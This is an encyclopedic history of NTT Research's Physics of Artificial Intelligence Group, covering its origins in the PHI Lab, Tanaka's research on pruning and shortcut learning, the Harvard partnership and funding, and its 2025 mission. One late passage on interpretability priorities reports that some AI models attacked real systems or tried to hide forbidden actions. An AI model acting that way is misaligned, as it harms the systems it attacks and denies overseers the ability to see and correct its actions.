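# NTT Research's Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group: Founding and History

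## The physics laboratory where the group began, 2019 to 2021

The Physics of Artificial Intelligence (PAI) Group is a small basic-research unit of NTT Research, the Californian research company of the Japanese telecommunications firm NTT. The physicist Hidenori Tanaka leads it. NTT Research (2025) announced the group on 10 April 2025 as a spin-off from its Physics and Informatics (PHI) Lab, where Tanaka already ran a team.

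### A laboratory for computing with light

NTT, formerly Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, already had more than 6,000 researchers when it decided to open a basic-research company in the United States. It set up NTT Research on 1 April 2019 as a wholly owned subsidiary in East Palo Alto, under Kazuhiro Gomi, the head of NTT America (NTT, 2019). The laboratories opened on 1 July, according to the parent company's journal, NTT Technical Review. NTT Research's *World-class research center opens in Palo Alto* (2019) reports a ceremony on 8 July. Fifteen researchers started work. The staff of about 50 given in NTT's March notice was a target for the next few years.

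The company had three laboratories. Tatsuaki Okamoto directed the one for cryptography and information security, and Hitonobu Tomoike directed the one for medical and health informatics. In the opening release, artificial intelligence appears only in connection with the medical laboratory, which planned to apply it to biological data. Yoshihisa Yamamoto, a specialist in quantum optics who had earlier worked at NTT's basic research laboratories and at Stanford, directed the PHI Lab.

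Yamamoto's laboratory looked for new kinds of computer, and its main project was the coherent Ising machine, named after the Ising model. Converge Digest's *NTT refines its Coherent Ising Machine* defines the model as a mathematical abstraction of magnetic systems made of competing spins. Each spin points up (+1) or down (−1), and each pair of spins has a coupling J that favours either agreement or disagreement. The energy of an arrangement is E = −Σ J<sub>ij</sub>s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>, summed over all pairs, so the lowest-energy arrangement best satisfies the couplings. Many problems of choosing the best combination can be written in this form. The maximum cut problem, for instance, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If every point becomes a spin and every link a coupling that favours disagreement, the lowest-energy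 arrangement gives the best division.

A coherent Ising machine searches for that arrangement with pulses of light. The PHI Lab's parent company, NTT, built the largest version in these years with Japan's National Institute of Informatics. NTT's *100,000-spin coherent Ising machine* (2021) explains how it works. More than 100,000 pulses, which begin as faint noise, circulate in a 5-kilometre loop of optical fibre. An amplifier in the loop strengthens light in only two opposite phases, so each pulse ends up in one of these phases, which represent spin up and spin down. On every trip round the loop, which takes about 25 microseconds, a detector measures all the pulses, an electronic circuit multiplies the measurements by the table of couplings, and the machine injects a small correcting pulse into each. After tens or hundreds of trips, the pulses settle into an arrangement of low energy.

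On a maximum cut problem with 100,000 points, the machine reached a reference score in 600 microseconds, while a conventional processor running simulated annealing, a standard search method, took 0.7 seconds. The solutions are approximate, and the comparison covers only one method on one kind of chip. NTT Research's *CIMs and the Dawn of a New Field of Study* also states that such machines can get stuck before they reach the lowest-energy state, and that the prototypes performed better than anyone could explain.

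### Why the laboratory wanted neuroscience

Each pulse in this machine responds to a weighted sum of all the other pulses and then takes one of two states. This is much like the simplest mathematical model of a neuron, and the laboratory's staff made the same comparison. *Coherent Ising machines* (Yamamoto, Leleu and colleagues, 2020) describes the device in terms of both quantum optics and neural networks. One of its co-authors was Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist who studies the theory of neural networks. *PHI Research*, NTT Research's page on the laboratory's aims, also describes rethinking the computer using principles found in neural networks.

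In NTT Research's 2020 post *Rethinking Computation*, the laboratory explained how neuroscience fitted with optics and quantum information. It said the broader goal was to use the principles of intelligent systems, including the brain, to redesign both classical and quantum computers. This was a statement of intent, and neither of the two early papers by Tanaka that NTT Research promoted that year involved an optical machine.

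Tanaka's arrival prompted the post. According to his online CV, he took a physics degree at Kyoto University in 2014 and a doctorate in applied physics at Harvard in 2018, then held a fellowship from Japan's Masason Foundation at Stanford, where Ganguli and Daniel Fisher advised him. In an NTT Research interview, *Computational Neuroscience*, he explained that he turned to neural networks by following a working rule that new theory becomes possible where there are new quantitative experiments. Towards the end of his doctorate, he saw such experiments coming from work on brains and on artificial networks. Ganguli was also one of four Stanford professors leading joint projects with the PHI Lab, so Tanaka and the lab already had a colleague in common.

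The laboratory says that it welcomed Tanaka in December 2019, and NTT Research's *Research Opens New Neural Network Model Pathway to Understanding the Brain* (2020) gives the same month. Tanaka's CV dates the NTT post from 2020, a difference of weeks that probably arises because the CV lists only years. A paper he presented in December 2019 lists NTT Research as his first affiliation, although he and his co-authors had done the work at Stanford.

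### A model of the salamander retina

*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It started from an artificial network that Stanford researchers had already trained to imitate a salamander's retina. The network takes in a short film and outputs the firing rate of a ganglion cell, the kind of nerve cell that carries signals out of the eye. Its first layer has eight types of unit, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions, for a total of 10,368 units.

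Although the network was trained only on natural scenes, it also responded as a real retina does to artificial stimuli that physiologists had used for decades. In the omitted stimulus response, for example, an experimenter shows a series of regular flashes and then leaves one out, and the cell fires a large burst. The burst comes later when the flashes are further apart, so the retina holds some trace of the rhythm. Reproducing this response with a network does not by itself explain it, because the network may be no better understood than the retina.

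Tanaka and his co-authors tried to get an explanation out of the network by shrinking it, in three steps:

1. They measured how much each first-layer unit contributes to the output. Imagine turning the stimulus up gradually from nothing to full strength. At each moment, multiply the unit's change in activity by the sensitivity of the output to that unit, and add up the products along the way. The contributions of all the units then sum exactly to the firing rate.
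2. They used the plainness of the stimuli to cut down the numbers. A flash that fills the whole field looks the same at every position, so the contributions of all units of one type can go into a single sum, and 10,368 numbers become 8. For a moving bar they become 288.
3. They kept only the types with large contributions and built a small network from those.

For the omitted flash, three types remained. One is an OFF type, which responds to dimming and produces the small reactions to the individual flashes. The other two are ON types, which respond to brightening and together produce the burst. The first ON type peaks early and adds up several recent flashes, so it contributes mostly when they come in quick succession. The second peaks late and responds only to the last flash, whatever the rhythm. The burst therefore comes earlier after fast flashes, when the early type contributes, than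 after slow ones, when the late type dominates.

This gave a new hypothesis that the omitted stimulus response arises from three pathways of bipolar cells, the retina's intermediate neurons. One earlier theory relied on bipolar cells that oscillate in time with the flashes, but later recordings did not find such oscillations. Another, with a single ON and a single OFF pathway, could explain a shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak. The new account avoided these problems in the model, but the researchers did not test it in a living retina. Some support comes from three other retinal responses: earlier firing to stronger stimuli, the burst when a moving bar reverses, and activity that runs slightly ahead of a moving object. For all three, the same procedure produced mechanisms much like those neuroscientists had already proposed, so it could at least find plausible answers.

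### SynFlow: pruning a network before training

Tanaka next applied the idea of reduction to the practical problem of pruning, which means removing connections from a neural network so that it is smaller and takes less computation to run. Engineers usually prune after training, which doesn't reduce the computation needed for training itself. Other researchers had shown that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can learn just as well alone, but they found them by repeatedly training and pruning, which took more computation than training the full network once. In 2020 Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues asked in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* whether one could identify such a subnetwork before training and without looking at any data.

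When existing methods for pruning before training, such as SNIP and GraSP, were set to remove nearly all of a network's connections, they emptied one whole layer while connections remained elsewhere. No signal can cross an empty layer, so the network cannot learn. The researchers called this failure layer-collapse and designed their method, SynFlow, to avoid it.

SynFlow gives each connection a score that measures how much of the network's total strength passes through it. For every route from an input to the output that uses the connection, SynFlow multiplies the sizes of the weights along the route (ignoring minus signs), then adds up the results. For example, a small network might have two inputs, A and B, two hidden units, H and K, and one output.

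| Connection | Weight | Score at the start | Score after removing B→H | Score after also removing B→K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→H | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B→H | 1 | 2 | removed | removed |
| A→K | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B→K | 3 | 3 | 3 | removed |
| H→output | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| K→output | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The connection A→H lies on one route, so its score is 3 × 2 = 6. The connection H→output lies on two routes, one from each input, so its score is (3 + 1) × 2 = 8. A→K has the largest weight in the network but not the largest score, because K's outgoing weight is small.

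At the start, the four scores in the first layer add up to 15, and so do the two in the second. The paper proves that scores of this general type obey a conservation law, like water in a system of pipes, so every layer of a simple network without bias terms has the same total. Connections in a layer with many connections therefore score lower on average. Suppose we keep only two of the six connections and remove the rest in one step. The two highest scores are 8 and 7, both in the second layer, so the first layer loses all its connections and no signal can pass through the network.

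Removing one connection at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal gives a different result. B→H is removed first, then B→K. Less strength now flows through K, so the score of K→output has fallen from 7 to 4, tying it with A→K for lowest. Removing either of these reduces the other's score to zero, so it is removed next, leaving the intact route A→H→output. As a large layer shrinks, each surviving connection holds a larger share of the total score, which protects it. According to the paper's theorem, the method never empties a layer when it could avoid doing so, provided that the scores are positive and conserved from layer to layer and each step removes less score than a whole layer holds. In the example, the single cut removed 15 points, a whole layer's score, while the first two small steps removed 2 points out of 15 and 3 out of 13.

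In practice Tanaka and colleagues used 100 steps. Since the score needs no data, that meant 100 passes through the network, compared with 1,000 for SNIP or GraSP on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. They compared SynFlow with SNIP, GraSP, random pruning and removing the smallest weights, on 12 combinations of image-recognition networks and datasets. SynFlow did best once fewer than about one connection in 30 remained, and they tested it down to one in 10,000. With milder pruning, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better. Recalculating SNIP's scores repeatedly during pruning improved its results, but it still collapsed well before the theoretical limit. Tanaka and colleagues described their work as mainly theoretical and did not claim that it would save energy directly.

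Tanaka and colleagues posted the first version in June 2020 and presented the paper at NeurIPS that December. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) still cites it among the established work on pruning before training. Patent Leaderboard's *Hidenori Tanaka*, a page in an online index of US patents, lists the paper's four authors as inventors on patent number 12,406,185, issued on 2 September 2025. Patent Leaderboard's *Daniel Kunin* counts this patent, Kunin's only one, under both NTT Research and Stanford University. That suggests joint ownership, though an index is weaker evidence than the patent office's own record.

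### The team inside the laboratory

It is unclear when Tanaka's team began. In 2025 NTT Research called it the "Intelligence Systems Group", while Tanaka's page lists it as the "Intelligent Systems/Neural Network Group". Neither source gives a founding date, and there is no known announcement of its founding. Tanaka's CV lists him as group leader from 2020, which fits the company's 2025 statement that the team had been at work for five years. But the July 2020 release described him only as a research scientist, and NTT Research (2021), which counted 18 scientists in the PHI Lab that November, did not mention a team under him. The CV may apply a later title to the whole period.

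These releases do not list members either. The papers show that Tanaka's early collaborators were mostly at Stanford. Tanaka's NTT Research staff profile lists two papers with Kunin from this period that extended the conservation laws from pruning to how networks change during training. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who was on the PAI Group's core team four years later, was first author on another paper, from 2021. Gautam Reddy, a physicist interested in how animals and machines learn, joined the PHI Lab in August 2021 and published with Tanaka the following year, but it is unclear whether Reddy formally belonged to the team. The earliest dated event in the team's own history is its move to Harvard in March 2022, according to Tanaka's page.

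## The partnership with Harvard and who paid for it

When Tanaka's team moved to Harvard in March 2022, NTT Research already had a joint research agreement with the university. The agreement's stated subject was how animals navigate.

### An agreement about animal navigation

The five-year project began in autumn 2021, and NTT Research (2022) announced it on 24 January 2022. Scientists from the PHI Lab and Harvard's Center for Brain Science (CBS) would study how animals stay flexible while navigating, research that might eventually help engineers design computers with a similar ability. Venkatesh Murthy, the neurobiologist who directs CBS, led the project for Harvard, and Gautam Reddy led it for NTT. The announcement does not mention Tanaka.

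Murthy and Reddy had worked together on how smell receptors respond to blends of odours. As a fellow at Harvard, Reddy had also studied the theory of how animals follow scent trails. One part of the new project continued this work and aimed to describe trail tracking quantitatively. The other part was meant to produce ideas for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error. Murthy's laboratory could record from many individual neurons while an animal performed a task, so the team could examine what the brain was computing as the animal moved.

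Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Collaboration with NTT Research to advance computational neurobiology* (2022) confirms the agreement and adds that the office coordinated it. The office filed the notice under "sponsored research", the usual term for research funded by an outside body. Neither side stated the amount. The office adapted the notice from NTT's press release, so it is not an independent account. By then, ten universities, including Harvard, had agreed to joint research with the PHI Lab.

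Two years later, NTT Research (2024) described the same agreement more broadly, as shared research into natural and artificial intelligence, and wrote mostly about Tanaka's Intelligent Systems Group. Reddy had left for Princeton by then. His papers with Murthy, on feedback in sensory systems and on algorithms for shaping behaviour, are close to the original subject, but the studies of AI models that NTT listed beside them are not. The partners may have widened the agreement, or NTT may have been listing everything its staff did at Harvard under it. It is hard to tell because the contract is not public.

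### NTT scientists at a Harvard center

Tanaka says the group physically relocated in 2022 "for an industry-academia collaboration", and has been an associate of CBS since that year. In the group's papers, Tanaka and Maya Okawa, another PHI Lab scientist, listed both CBS and NTT's laboratories in Sunnyvale as affiliations and used Harvard email addresses. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, of the University of Michigan, was an intern at the PHI Lab and an affiliate of CBS.

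Two papers from the team's work there came out in 2023, before the 2024 gift, so the gift did not pay for them. Both acknowledge a US National Science Foundation grant that partly supported Lubana, so the work had some public funding alongside NTT's.

### Removing a model's reliance on misleading cues

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts. If cows usually appear on grass, a network can label a photograph correctly by recognising the grass, and then fail when the cow is on a beach. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether further training can remove such a shortcut. They presented the paper in 2023 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

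In one experiment they created the shortcut themselves by adding a tiny box to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The box's position revealed the class. They trained networks on data in which a set share of the images had boxes, then fine-tuned them (trained them a little more) on 2,500 images without boxes. They tested each network in four ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when 60% of the original training images had boxes. In the last column, the box's position indicates one class but the picture belongs to another, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the box.

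| Method | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Usual box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| The new method, CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on clean pictures but still followed the box whenever there was one. Testing it only on clean pictures would have made the problem seem solved.

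The researchers explained this with the geometry of training. Each possible setting of a network's weights can be pictured as a point on a map, with the network's error, or loss, as the height of the ground. The straight line between two trained networks, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, consists of the blends (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ as t goes from 0 to 1. The two networks are linearly connected if the loss at each point on this line is no higher than the same blend of their own losses. Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if two networks are not linearly connected, however their interchangeable units are ordered, they must rely on different features of the image. They showed this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments on larger ones.

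Fine-tuning with small steps usually left a network linearly connected to its starting point, and in the experiments such networks generally kept the old habit. Large steps could break the connection, but they also risk damaging the useful things the network has learned. CBFT, short for connectivity-based fine-tuning, breaks it on purpose by adding two terms to the ordinary training goal:

- The barrier term is |1 − L|, where L is the loss on images with boxes at a random point on the line back to the original network. Reducing this term raises a ridge of height about 1 between the old network and the new one.
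- The invariance term measures how far the network's average internal response to each class differs between images with boxes and images without. Reducing it teaches the network to ignore the box.

This worked well on CIFAR-10. Accuracy hardly depended on the box, and it fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing, when the box was on the wrong picture. The paper describes the resulting networks as completely invariant to the cues, but its results on the 100-class set CIFAR-100 don't support so strong a claim. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images had boxes, the CBFT network scored 72.9% with the usual box and only 28.5% without one. It still followed the box in 46% of cases when the picture was wrong.

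In 2024, NTT Research described the paper as addressing bias in AI using insights from cognitive science. The main tests used planted visual cues to study bias in image classifiers, and Lubana and colleagues left more natural settings to future work.

### How image generators learn to combine concepts

The second paper, presented at NeurIPS in December 2023, was about diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing random noise step by step. Such a model can often combine concepts it has learned to draw things that were not in its training data, but it also fails unpredictably. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked to do the same for a panda, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead.

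Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using a small, fully controlled set of images. Each image showed one shape that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on four of them: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one respect. Of the four combinations left out of training, three differ in one respect from the nearest training example, and the small blue triangle differs in two.

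The model learned the combinations in order of this distance. It drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but made nearly everything red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. Blue appeared in the nearer new combinations around the twentieth pass. The small blue triangle appeared last, quite suddenly, around the fortieth.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the suddenness to multiplication. A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its shape, size and colour are all right, so they scored it by multiplying the three probabilities. If shape and size are each 95% reliable and colour is 10% reliable, the product is 9%. If colour improves to 90%, the product jumps to 81%, while the average of the three rises only from 67% to 93%.

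They also put the idea into a simple formula. If a model has a probability p of picking up a skill at each step, the chance that it has a given skill after t steps is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>, and the chance that it has all of n independent skills is (1 − (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 5%, the chance of having one particular skill rises from 40% after 10 steps to 95% after 60, while the chance of having three particular skills rises from 6% to 87%. The combined ability therefore stays low for longer and then climbs more steeply.

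This may partly explain why large models sometimes seem to gain abilities all at once. However, some of the sharpness comes from the choice of score, since the average of the same three measurements rose more smoothly. In this experiment, the model also learned colour late, which held back everything that depended on it.

The model started learning to change colour once its training data included about ten pictures of a large blue circle. The threshold for learning to change shape, which depended on the number of large red triangles, was higher. Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to keep a model from learning something harmful without removing every example, as long as the number left is below the threshold. In another training set, only triangles were labelled "small", and the model drew small triangles when prompted for small circles. Fine-tuning did not fix this.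 Depending on which examples the researchers added, the model either kept making the mistake or lost concepts it had already learned.

A test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, partly reproduced the pattern. The model took longer to learn to generate men, who were less common in the data, and Okawa and colleagues advise training for longer to avoid poor results for less common groups. They compare their small models to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, and say the models are useful for forming hypotheses but not for drawing direct conclusions about large commercial systems.

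### The 2024 gift

On 11 April 2024 NTT Research announced that the NTT Research Foundation had made a gift to Harvard to establish the CBS-NTT program. The gift was for two years, renewable for up to three more, and would total over $1.7 million if renewed. Harvard could use it to support two postdoctoral researchers, technology, facilities, travel and guest speakers. According to NTT, Harvard kept full control over administering the fund. The Harvard Gazette's *Gift establishes new program in physics of intelligence* repeats the amount and terms, and quotes Kazuhiro Gomi, the head of NTT Research, calling it a "free gift".

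The $1.7 million gift averaged about $340,000 a year over five years, enough for a small fellowship program at Harvard. NTT gave its annual research and development budget at the time as $3.6 billion, so the yearly amount was about 0.009% of that budget. The budget covers the whole NTT group, and the gift may not have come from it.

The foundation is a nonprofit under US tax law, while Tanaka's group was part of a company. Legally, the gift supported a Harvard program and not the group itself, although people at Harvard did not always make the distinction. The Harvard Center for Brain Science's *NTT Research gift establishes CBS-NTT Fellowship Program* (2024) names the company in its title. Harvard University's advertisement for up to two fellows, with applications considered from 20 October 2024, also named the company. It promised the fellows "substantial independence" and listed Murthy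 as the contact, which fits NTT's statement that Harvard was in control.

*Harvard Center for Brain Science Receives Up to $1.7 Million Gift*, an article by Chae, Djerdjerian and Fields in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, quotes Gomi as saying that the gift came from "some bidding process". NTT Research had got to know professors and laboratories at each candidate institution and looked for people who were "in line with what we think and what we dream of". Gomi did not name the other candidates. Harvard had an obvious advantage because it already had the joint agreement and Tanaka's team had worked at CBS for two years.

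Gomi told the newspaper that the option to extend the gift would allow innovative research without too much pressure for quick results. Tanaka said industry funding would make it easier to recruit from different departments, such as physics, psychology and electrical engineering. Murthy said the exact next steps were still undecided. "This is new for all of us," he said, and asked how one could explain intelligent behaviour in equations.

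Tanaka's CV lists a visiting post from 2023 at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Physics of Intelligence, so another university was using the field's name before the gift. Murthy spoke of "what we are calling the 'Physics of Intelligence'" in Harvard MCB's *New Fellowship Program with Center for Brain Science*, a notice from his department. NTT Research later said that its vision of the field had first formed in collaboration with CBS. It is unclear who used the name first.

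### After the first two years

If the gift began when NTT announced it, its first two years ended in spring 2026, but the program's name remained in use. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, a study of how small language models represent the positions of cities, lists the program as an affiliation. In July 2026, NTT Research's *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026) listed several authors under the program and Tanaka as its director. Tanaka, a company employee, was therefore leading a program at Harvard that the company's foundation had paid for, though Tanaka may not have controlled the fund.

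None of this proves that the foundation renewed the gift. Harvard began considering applicants only in October 2024, so two-year fellowships could have continued past spring 2026 on the original money. Neither Harvard nor NTT has publicly announced a renewal or said what happened to the joint research agreement when its five years ended in autumn 2026.

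## The April 2025 announcement and the group's mission

Tanaka's team had spent three years at Harvard when NTT Research made it a separate group. The company announced the PAI Group on 10 April 2025. Gomi and Tanaka presented the idea that month at the company's annual Upgrade conference in San Francisco.

NTT Research gave two reasons for founding the group. The PHI Lab first wanted to understand the "black box" of AI so that it could design computers that use far less power. Trust and safety became critical later, as AI advanced and industry adopted it. The energy motive is hard to see in some of the team's early work, such as the retina study, which aimed to explain a network. The lab was already concerned with trust well before the launch. In September 2023, NTT Research (2023) described a PHI Lab initiative on responsible AI, and Yamamoto, the lab's director, spoke of a "Physics of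 Intelligence for Trustable AI".

Most of the energy research stayed in the PHI Lab, which was working on optical computing and devices made from thin films of lithium niobate, a crystal used to control light. The new group would look for lessons in the brain, which uses far less power than a large language model.

The academic partners were all old colleagues. The group would keep working with Murthy's center at Harvard and with Gautam Reddy, by then at Princeton, and it planned to work with Surya Ganguli, who had advised Tanaka at Stanford.

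Two trade publications covered the presentations. Ubergizmo quotes Gomi's definition of the physics of AI as "let's uncover and understand how AI works", and reports Gomi's concern that energy use, privacy and trust could hold AI back. According to Computer Weekly's *NTT Upgrade 2025* (2025), Tanaka told the audience that AI would without question become more intelligent than people, and that harmony between the two depended on understanding. Tanaka called AI a "dream box" for the science of intelligence because researchers can observe its workings directly. Tanaka also contrasted dystopian Western stories about AI with more optimistic Japanese ones, and warned that AI could reinforce political and social polarization. Both articles reuse parts of NTT's release, so they are better evidence of what Gomi and Tanaka said than of what the group had achieved.

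### The three-part mission

The launch release sets out three aims:

1. To understand the mechanisms of AI more deeply, so that developers can build ethics in "from within" and need not rely on "a patchwork of fine-tuning".
2. To create "systematically controllable spaces" in which researchers can watch an AI system learn and make predictions step by step, as in experimental physics.
3. To heal a "breach of trust" between AI and the people who operate it, through "improved operations and data control".

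Developers first train a model on a very large body of data, which sets its weights, the numbers that control how strongly each connection passes on a signal. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as polite answers or refusals to help with a crime. Each training step changes every weight w slightly to reduce the error L on those examples, replacing w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

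The team's 2023 experiments with planted boxes showed that a model can still rely on the same cues as before even when it answers the new examples correctly.

### A controlled experiment in miniature

NTT Research explained the 2023 paper with the example of a network that can recognise fish by their shape or by the colour of the background. A toy version, small enough to work out by hand, shows the benefits of a controllable setting.

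Suppose every picture contains a fish or a bird, and in the training pictures the fish are always on blue and the birds always on green. The model scores each picture as a × shape + b × colour. The target score is +1 for a fish and −1 for a bird. Shape is +1 for a fish and −1 for a bird. Colour is +2 for blue, −2 for green and 0 for grey, with larger numbers than shape because the background fills more of the picture. The weights a and b start at zero. With a step size of 0.1 and the usual squared error, each step adds 0.1 × (1 − score of a fish on blue) to a, and twice that to b.

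| Stage | a (shape) | b (colour) | Fish on blue | Fish on grey | Fish on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| After 2 steps | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| End of training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Then fine-tuned on grey backgrounds | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Or fine-tuned on mixed backgrounds | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

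At the end of training, the model scores every training picture exactly right, but four-fifths of its score comes from the background, so it mistakes a fish on a green background for a bird. Fine-tuning on grey backgrounds doesn't fix this, even though the model then scores every grey picture perfectly. Colour is zero in those pictures, so b doesn't change, and a green background still takes 0.8 off a fish's score. b falls to zero only when the model is fine-tuned on pictures that show each animal equally often on each colour.

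An experimenter can discover all this because the setting is fully known. One new picture, a fish on a green background, is enough to separate the two explanations, and the experimenter can tell from the weights when the model began relying on the accidental cue. In a dataset of millions of internet photographs, by contrast, nobody knows all the accidental cues.

Better examples may not be enough to change how a deep network works. "Changing the mechanism requires you to go over the mountain," Tanaka said in the release, referring to the region of high error between one solution and another. But CBFT, the team's method for doing this, is itself a kind of fine-tuning, so the contrast between ethics from within and fine-tuning is less sharp than the mission statement suggests. The important distinction is whether training changes the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

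### What could be tested

Researchers can test whether a model still relies on a particular cue by changing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023 Tanaka gave an example that could be checked this way: a system that should set credit limits based on creditworthiness, not gender. Researchers can't check whether "ethics" in general has been built into a model, because NTT Research has not said which principles it means or what would count as having built them in.

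The team was already making controllable settings before the April 2025 announcement. Tanaka's website lists 2024 papers that used artificial tasks, including one on step-by-step reasoning in which a model finds its way through a network of points, and one on how language models respond to random sequences of two symbols. Findings from such tasks may not hold elsewhere, but this can be tested case by case.

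Restoring trust is the vaguest aim. NTT Research did not explain what "improved operations" or "data control" would involve, or how it would measure a breach of trust. A survey could show whether people trust AI more, but more trust would be a bad result if the systems were unreliable. A better target would be for people's confidence in an answer to match the chance that it is right. One relevant paper in NTT Research's announcement for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, is about estimating uncertainty in text that language models generate. Tanaka linked the research to trust more generally in NTT Research's announcement for ICML 2025, saying that fairness, openness and security begin with studying AI "at a fundamental level".

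### The claimed track record

The launch release also listed three earlier contributions, including a pruning algorithm, evidently SynFlow, with "over 750 citations in just 4 years". The paper came out in 2020, so the period is about right. The figure is plausible but unconfirmed, because NTT did not say which index it used and indexes count differently. Citations measure how much attention the method got, and some may come from researchers trying to improve on it.

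The claim about bias is more doubtful. NTT Research credited the team with "a bias-removal algorithm for large language models" and said the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had recognized it for its scientific and practical insights. Ubergizmo repeated the claim, but neither source named a NIST document or a paper.

The paper is probably *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, the source of CBFT. It proposes a method for removing bias, and no other title on Tanaka's list of publications fits as well. If so, the launch release misdescribed it, because its experiments were on image classifiers, and the company's 2023 release about the paper describes a method for deep neural networks in general, without mentioning language models or NIST.

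The obvious candidate for the NIST document, Special Publication 1270 on identifying and managing bias in AI, also does not fit. NIST published it in March 2022, according to *AI Research*, the agency's page on harmful bias, about eight months before Lubana and colleagues first posted their paper on 15 November 2022. NIST may have cited the paper elsewhere, and a citation may be all that NTT meant. But no NIST document that recognizes the paper has turned up, and NTT, the only source for the claim, has not named one.

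The last item, "new insights into the dynamics of how AI learns concepts", is loosely worded but has the best support. It fits the 2023 study in which an image generator learned to combine shape, size and colour. That study reported a specific pattern, which other researchers can try to reproduce.

### One aim in several wordings

Tanaka and NTT have described the purpose of this research differently to different audiences. In *Natural Science of Artificial Intelligence for Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient AI*, Tanaka (2024) told a March 2024 symposium of MIT's Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions that industrial revolutions lead to new physics. By contrast, MATS, a program that trains researchers in AI safety, calls the Harvard team the "Science of AI for Alignment" group on its page about Tanaka and describes the team's purpose as understanding AI models "for alignment and safety".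 Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

NTT Research put trust first when it launched the group in 2025. The group's web page, *PAI Lab*, also mentions trust, but it describes a grander ambition to discover the laws that govern artificial intelligence and draws a comparison with Newton's F = ma and Einstein's E = mc². By July 2026, the practical purpose was less prominent. In NTT Research's announcement of that summer's papers, Tanaka said, "Our goal is to better understand how intelligence works," and the closing description of the group mentions neither trust nor safety.

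These wordings are compatible, and some of the differences come from tailoring them to the audience, but they imply different standards of success. Someone who joined through MATS might ask whether the research had made any AI system safer. A physicist might ask for a law, meaning a relation that, like Newton's, gives correct numbers for systems its discoverers never examined. The group's closest equivalents so far are the conservation law behind SynFlow, proved for a limited class of networks, and the formula for how separate skills combine.

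### Small models and full explanations

The main objection to the group's method, which Okawa and colleagues acknowledged in their own work, is that findings from small models may not hold for large ones. The researchers chose the structure of the data a small model learns from, but a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable, learns from vast amounts of text and images and may solve the same problem differently.

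Researchers who studied InceptionV1, an older image classifier, could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. This helped to persuade many of them that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, an idea known as superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, argues that the real causes were flaws in that network's design and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, much of the field drew a general conclusion from an unrepresentative network, and large models are easier to understand than many people feared, which would help the group's mission.

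Others have become less hopeful about complete explanations. In the month the group launched, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track towards something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from that goal. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team now favoured research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

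Urgency was another reason for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer faults by reading their output. Some models had also attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

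Tanaka's favourite historical comparison is with the steam engine. The slides from the 2024 talk date the first commercially successful steam engine to 1712 and the birth of thermodynamics to 1824. If AI followed the same pattern, theory would come far too late to help with the systems now in use.

In the group's defence, its aim differs somewhat from the one Anthropic's team gave up. That team had tried to break particular large models into parts and describe how the parts work together. The PAI Group mostly looks for regularities in how networks learn, which can be useful without a full list of parts, just as the laws of thermodynamics can be used without following each molecule of steam. Lindsey's team has also kept some basic research on how models think and generalize.

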